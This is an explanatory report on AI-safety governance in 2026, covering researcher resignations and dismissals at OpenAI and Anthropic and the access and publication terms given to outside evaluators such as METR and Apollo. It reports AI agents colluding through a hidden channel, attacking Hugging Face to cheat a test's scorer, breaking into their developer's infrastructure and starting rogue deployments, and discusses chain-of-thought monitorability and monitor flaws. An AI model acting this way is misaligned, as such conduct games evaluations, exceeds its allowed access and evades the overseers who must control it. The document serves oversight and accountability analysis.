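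The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" raises a similar difficulty. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed it, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), or more than 1,300, according to Nolan. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

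Support from these leaders made it safer for their staff to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how willing employees are to contradict their managers. An executive's signature doesn't commit the company to anything, and after requesting government action, the company can continue at full speed until the government responds.

Developers have sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed releases also suggests that internal objections can have consequences. The training pause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI could hardly have ignored an attack on another company. It doesn't show what happens when only the safety staff know about a problem.

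### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wasn't on the safety staff, and nobody has reported that Anthropic mistreated him. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first.

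In Hirschman's terms, Coxon used exit to gain a voice. He also urged researchers who remained at the companies to consider demanding different conditions. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up that money made his warning more credible. Under Anthropic's ordinary terms he hadn't earned the equity yet, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take back equity that Kokotajlo had already earned.

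Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 resignation post drew 6.1 million, and a letter by Mrinank Sharma, who left as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against AI data centres earlier that year. He also warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, so a larger audience doesn't make Coxon's warning better founded than Leike's.

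Coxon's resignation prompted his colleagues Hubinger and Marks to make their statements, and led Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, to call his account "broadly accurate". Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk".

Whether the post changed any legislation is less clear. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators behind one bill. But IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that Cruz and Sanders were working on legislation separately, and Sanders had called for AI regulation before Coxon resigned.

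Coxon gave overseers little to investigate, because his warning was about the future and a regulator can't open a case on a prediction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would later lead companies to skip steps in oversight. If Anthropic starts skipping steps, Coxon won't be there to notice, and overseers will have to learn of it from someone who still works there.

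## What is known about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026?

Within a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. The three deny leaking anything and say the company punished them for pressing safety concerns or working with outside evaluators. Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute, but the two sides agree on much of what happened.

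### What the three worked on

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper about reading a model's chain of thought to understand how it makes decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction of the case. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. The paper argued that developers should preserve the ability to check models this way, which researchers call monitorability. It is only possible if a model writes down its reasoning.

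In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

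Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal chat system and the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was thus both a member of an outside investigation and a campaigner on how companies should design models.

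Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three later wrote that she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

The three researchers had been open about their views. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi quotes both posts.

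### The leak investigation

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

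Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. Nobody has publicly established who the source was. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. In its first statement, OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but didn't identify them or the outside organisation involved. A *Journal* reporter named the three soon afterwards, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

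### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep frontier models monitorable, support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and fulfil its promise to embed outside safety auditors.

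On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three published the letter the next day. On 9 October, OpenAI replied publicly that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It added that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

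As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have said it supported the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. Its later treatment of evaluators and their contacts is better evidence of what it intended.

### The two accounts compared

| Question | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke rules on sensitive information more than once; their safety concerns played no part | They had pressed safety concerns or worked closely with outside evaluators |
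| Did they reveal secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information; the company hasn't specified what it was | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not The Information's source |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Staff were developing policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and the three followed the norms of the time |
| Was it wrong to use Signal? | The company hadn't approved Signal, but its use wasn't the only reason | Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
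| What reasons did they get? | The company hasn't said publicly how much it told them | They got brief spoken reasons and nothing in writing |
| What about the executive's email? | The access itself wasn't a problem | Wang had old access from recruiting work, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Mishandling" is broader than "leaking", so an employee could mishandle a secret by discussing it on an unapproved app, even with someone entitled to know it. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source. The two sides disagree mainly about OpenAI's motive and whether the three knew, or should have known, that they were breaking a rule.

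Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. He later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had mentioned a third party and "unsanctioned channels". Both descriptions would fit his Signal chats with Greenblatt, who was working for METR at the time. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link it to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. This wording suggests that some of the alleged misconduct concerned that work.

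Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal, but it didn't. She says her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own, and that in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately.

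OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it's unclear which of Wang's actions OpenAI considered a violation. If Wang is right, the IT department should have a record of her request. OpenAI could also say whether it accuses her of anything besides opening the email, without revealing what the email was about.

### What we can infer without knowing the motive

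All three researchers were prominent safety advocates. This fits their claim of retaliation but is only weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because an honest leak investigation could easily have picked out the same people. The leak was about monitorability, and OpenAI reportedly suspected Greenblatt. The employees who spoke with him most were likely to be safety researchers who cared about that subject.

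As with Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal, it would help more to know how OpenAI treated other employees, such as those it questioned about the leak. Suppose investigators found disappearing messages on eight employees' phones, and OpenAI dismissed only the three who had publicly criticised it. The dismissals would then be much more likely to be retaliation. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if similar violations had led it to dismiss people with no history of criticism.

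According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record includes threats to take back departing employees' equity, which OpenAI admitted were in its agreements. But OpenAI's motive for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner is also disputed, so his case is weak evidence of its motive here.

OpenAI dismissed the person who knew most about its technical contacts with METR and who had argued for giving METR more access. Even if it had good reason, his replacement would need time to learn the work and might be less candid with evaluators.

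The vague explanation makes this worse. Employees who know only that a colleague lost his job over "sensitive information" can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed, and may avoid all of them. If OpenAI had told staff that it dismissed someone for sending out the design of a model, an engineer would know that discussing test logs with METR was still safe. Employees also now know that a leak investigation can reach their personal phones.

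The three say this is already happening. Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues reported being afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who did either "could be next, without being told why".

These claims are plausible, given Morrison and Milliken's findings on how stories of punishment spread. But they come from the dismissed researchers, who want the public to see the harm in what OpenAI did and haven't identified the colleagues. thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented. Some may be frightened, but others may think the company was right or may not want to discuss a confidential matter.

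The three blamed part of the effect on the "very public manner" in which OpenAI communicated about the dismissals, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's initial refusal to name them somewhat weakens this claim. Wang also alleged that people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three. That would be more damaging if true, but outsiders can't check it.

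### The case for OpenAI

The internal design of a frontier model can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. If employees discuss the design on personal phones, a spy could learn about it without breaking into OpenAI's servers. Researchers who worry about a dangerous race between developers also have a reason to want such secrets protected, because a leaked technique could help others build equally powerful models that are harder to monitor. Aschenbrenner, one of OpenAI's best-known internal critics, had complained that its security was too weak.

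Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also destroy the record an investigator would need. If Korbak and Balesni discussed nothing confidential, they may have deleted the evidence that would have cleared them. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it couldn't rely on staff who discussed sensitive work in a way it couldn't check. This would justify a loss of trust, but it doesn't prove that they leaked anything.

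Better control of secrets could even help outside evaluators. Executives will give METR less access if they expect every conversation with it to end up in the press, so they may allow more if they trust their staff to keep technical secrets.

OpenAI also has reasons not to explain the dismissals in public. A detailed accusation could reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, invade the employees' privacy or lead to a defamation suit. Even thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that there are legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining them. Being specific didn't help OpenAI in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and when he described it in public, many people thought it was too minor to justify dismissing him.

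These reasons do less to justify withholding details from the employees themselves. OpenAI could have told Balesni which document or message broke which rule without telling the public. Its lawyers may have advised against giving him a written account that he could use in court, but that would protect the company from a legal claim rather than protect its secrets. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

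OpenAI could also show the evidence to someone who would keep it confidential, such as the Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter. The committee could examine the phone records, the policies and the treatment of other employees, and then say, without publishing the material, whether it found the dismissals justified. Many employees would probably find that more reassuring than another statement from the managers who made the decision.

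### Would written rules have prevented the dispute?

Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may interact with auditors. OpenAI says its policies were already clear, but the three researchers wrote that policies were still developing during an unprecedented investigation. A dated document listing approved apps, permitted subjects and who could authorise exceptions would have made this disagreement easy to resolve.

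Such a rule would have helped most with the use of Signal. If OpenAI had told Korbak to use only its internal chat system with METR's team, he would have either complied or knowingly broken the rule. The company would also have had a record of what he said. But managers might read that record, which could make employees less willing to tell an evaluator about their doubts.

Rules about which subjects staff can discuss are harder to write. When Anthropic gave METR access like an employee's in October, it told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. A rule like this would give someone in Korbak's position a clear limit. It would help Balesni less, because his proposal was about which architectures companies should avoid. Even a version of the proposal without technical details might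 suggest to a well-informed reader that OpenAI was considering such a design.

A rule on contact with auditors would also have been hard to apply to Greenblatt because he had two roles. It would cover him while he analysed logs for METR, but perhaps not while he campaigned on model design. Balesni says he had authorisation for contact with Greenblatt as a campaigner. If Balesni had received it in writing, with the subject and the app specified, he and OpenAI could now compare what he did with what he was permitted to do.

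A rule about outside contacts wouldn't have prevented the dispute over Wang, which concerned an inbox inside the company. Written rules also can't stop managers from using a violation as a pretext. If a rule is so strict that most busy researchers break it, managers can choose whom to punish and still point to a real violation. OpenAI would also have to enforce its rules consistently.

Clear rules could have kept Korbak and Balesni out of trouble if Signal was the main problem. Such rules would have helped much less if OpenAI has evidence of a serious leak, or if it wanted to dismiss the three anyway.

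### What happened next

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

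The question about other employees could help test the company's motive. But members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter. They would need a committee to issue a subpoena.

The letter also repeated a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, protecting whistleblowers from dismissal would not have fixed the failure, because the employees had raised the right problem with people who had the power to act and didn't.

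The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of four outside assessors it signed agreements with on 16 November. thezvi argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. The agreements don't show whether the dismissals made OpenAI more restrictive, because it might have offered the same terms anyway.

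On the same day, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety but doesn't mention the dismissals. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

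By early December, none of the three appeared to have sued OpenAI over their dismissal. The company also didn't appear to have published the rules on outside contact they had requested, even though its agreements with the four assessors meant more of its employees would soon be talking to outsiders.

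## How much can outside evaluators see, and who decides what they publish?

Outside evaluators have gained a lot of access since 2023, when METR's testers did not see the final version of GPT-4. Some now read internal documents and interview staff, and one team has desks at Anthropic. But the developer still decides what they may examine and can usually remove at least some information from what they publish.

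In 2025, most outside testing still meant querying a model shortly before its launch, without seeing its internals. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it gave testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and the company had the final say over its system card, its document describing a model's tests. OpenAI had also reportedly cut testing time from months to days, though the report is disputed.

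Researchers who had no agreement with a developer could test only its public products, and they risked losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to penalise safety research done in good faith.

Evaluators then began to look beyond the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR acknowledged that this process wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

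### Access and assurance

One scheme divides evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to a model and read the answers, but learns little else. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internals and provides comprehensive information about it. The scheme is an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give.

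Black-box access may be enough to evaluate a minor update to a familiar model. But it's a poor way to find out whether a new model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, since its answers would look the same either way.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how far other people can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

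An arrangement can give evaluators extensive access but provide little assurance. An evaluator with white-box access for two days may find a serious fault, but can conclude little from finding none. Neither access nor assurance helps the public if the company can block the report.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company provided its most capable model and raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public facts that could appear in the public version.

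The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

But a company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without an announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information.

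This right to leave silently could make the industry look safer than it is. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on only the other four. There's no sign that this happened, but readers couldn't have known if it had. For the same reason, readers can't tell from xAI's absence from the report whether METR never asked it, it declined, or it left partway through.

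METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice. Avoiding comparisons between developers harms the public more, because readers can't tell which one monitors its agents worst, and a company has less to fear from ranking last.

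METR still published the uncomfortable conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

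OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

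The investigators got a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators received most of this evidence late. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. During that visit and a second one in early August, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

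If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts, which the company under investigation had chosen. The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

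The investigators tested whether the evidence was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check didn't require them to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts, but it relied on OpenAI's copy of the message board.

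Some important things remained out of reach:

- They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- They were not to assess how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to fix.

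Without the main model, the investigators couldn't rerun the test under different conditions to see what made the agents behave as they did. METR had said a thorough inquiry should cover this. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to find out whether particular training had encouraged such behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation, described as "brief" in its title, was of the narrower kind.

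The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. They saw no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. More days on site would have let people check more of its work.

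OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. It had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

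The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Readers can't see a change of emphasis the way they can see a marked redaction. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

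This concern is reasonable, since OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone. But it means evaluators may feel the most pressure to be gentle about the most serious incidents, which are the ones a company would most like to hide.

### Tests of monitoring systems

METR has also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks testing Anthropic's. METR (2026) reported that the researcher had substantial access to the relevant internal systems and information, and that staff were available to answer questions throughout.

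OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face inquiry. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

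The publication terms were much stricter than the access terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't disclose anything OpenAI redacted on their own, though they expected more transparency in future.

So the same organisations worked at the same company in the same weeks under two different rules about redactions. If an evaluator doesn't mention redactions in two reports, readers can't assume the omission means the same thing in both.

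### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

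Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

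These replies don't rule out what the sources said. Anthropic's answer confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. A company can also have a lot of control through redactions alone if "confidential" is defined broadly. The Indian Express described a contract, seen by Reuters, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring tool misses 30% of what agents do on one type of computer cluster. The company removes the percentage, which would show how well its security works, and the type of cluster, which would reveal its infrastructure. Each redaction is defensible, but together they leave readers knowing only that the tool misses some actions, which is true of almost any tool.

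One person told Reuters that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible in its talks with some evaluators. Reuters hadn't yet published its story, so public embarrassment over it can't explain the change, although Anthropic may have known a story was coming. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, CNA reported.

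Anthropic's system has three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, after redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Internal systems, much as an employee would | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in the first tier and was reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

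It makes some sense to give a new evaluator less freedom until it has learned how the company's models work. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier also has a reason to please the company, which decides whether it does. The public also can't learn much from favourable reviews in the first tier, because Anthropic could have withheld approval to publish an unfavourable one.

METR's terms with Anthropic are the best that any evaluator is known to have obtained from a frontier developer. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share most information with METR's six embedded staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can't veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories" (in translation). METR may say publicly whether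 it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. The exclusion of architecture matters most for safety, because it covers the kind of design choice that worried the three dismissed OpenAI researchers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. METR would then rely on Anthropic to recognise when the stakes are high enough.

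The METR team also works separately from its colleagues, and even METR researchers collaborating with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects secrets, but it leaves fewer people who can challenge the team's conclusions before publication or notice if it has grown too close to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's pilot

The agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offer less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI said assessors might receive resources including model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on what it and OpenAI agree it needs.

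METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check the footnote and METR's proposal, which are both public.

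Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms, which thezvi quotes, protect the reports fairly well against censorship.

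The rules on talking to employees are weaker. OpenAI approves which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a problem with the assessors without the company knowing. This could discourage the people METR hoped to reach when it asked for private interviews, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's own contact at the company.

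Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule stops an evaluator from publishing a mistaken remark as fact. It works less well when an employee's memory is the only evidence of something, such as a meeting where a manager decided to skip a test.

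Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show what staff say to each other when no evaluator is questioning them. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

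The other two agreements are further from an audit. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi, even though the public has no other way to learn about them. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. thezvi compared this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance about OpenAI.

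If Apollo started when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months will end around March 2027, so the public will have to wait to see how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

### The developers compared

| Developer and arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Publication | Redactions | Who can end it |
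|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with METR's embedded team | Internal systems, roughly as for its own risk staff, but not architecture, customer data or legally privileged information | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, except about excluded subjects | No veto for Anthropic | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Not known; presumably either side, since the arrangement is voluntary |
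| OpenAI, with four assessors | Selected models, records and tools, which differ by assessor | Approved staff for Apollo; others only once OpenAI is involved | After OpenAI removes confidential information; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks at first; terms for ending early not known |
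| Google and Meta, in METR's pilot | Most capable internal model, raw chain of thought and non-public information | Not known | No veto over the public report | Any non-public information about the company | The company, silently, until it approved the release of its information |
| xAI | Not in METR's published pilot; other terms not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The table compares the terms companies have announced, not how they apply them. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than it had first planned, and another company could give less than it promised. Google and Meta accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic in METR's pilot, but much less is publicly known about what they have offered evaluators since. Google DeepMind and xAI also have testing agreements with the US government's institute, but we can't infer from those agreements whether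 either company would let a nonprofit publish criticism.

### How independent are the evaluators?

All of these evaluators work at a developer because the developer agreed to have them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators get privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September 2026 asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord, which leading AI executives signed that month, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, according to The Indian Express.

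METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for these assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face inquiry. Over the three visits, OpenAI also raised the speed at which the investigators could run its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute.

The free credits are a smaller gift than they sound, because METR can't spend them on anything else and could probably have paid for them itself. METR says it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, and the credits were worth about half of one per cent of that. Only OpenAI could have supplied the transcripts, so relying on it for access threatens METR's independence much more than relying on it for credits. A donor with a stake in an AI company could also create a conflict of interest that METR's refusal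 of fees doesn't remove.

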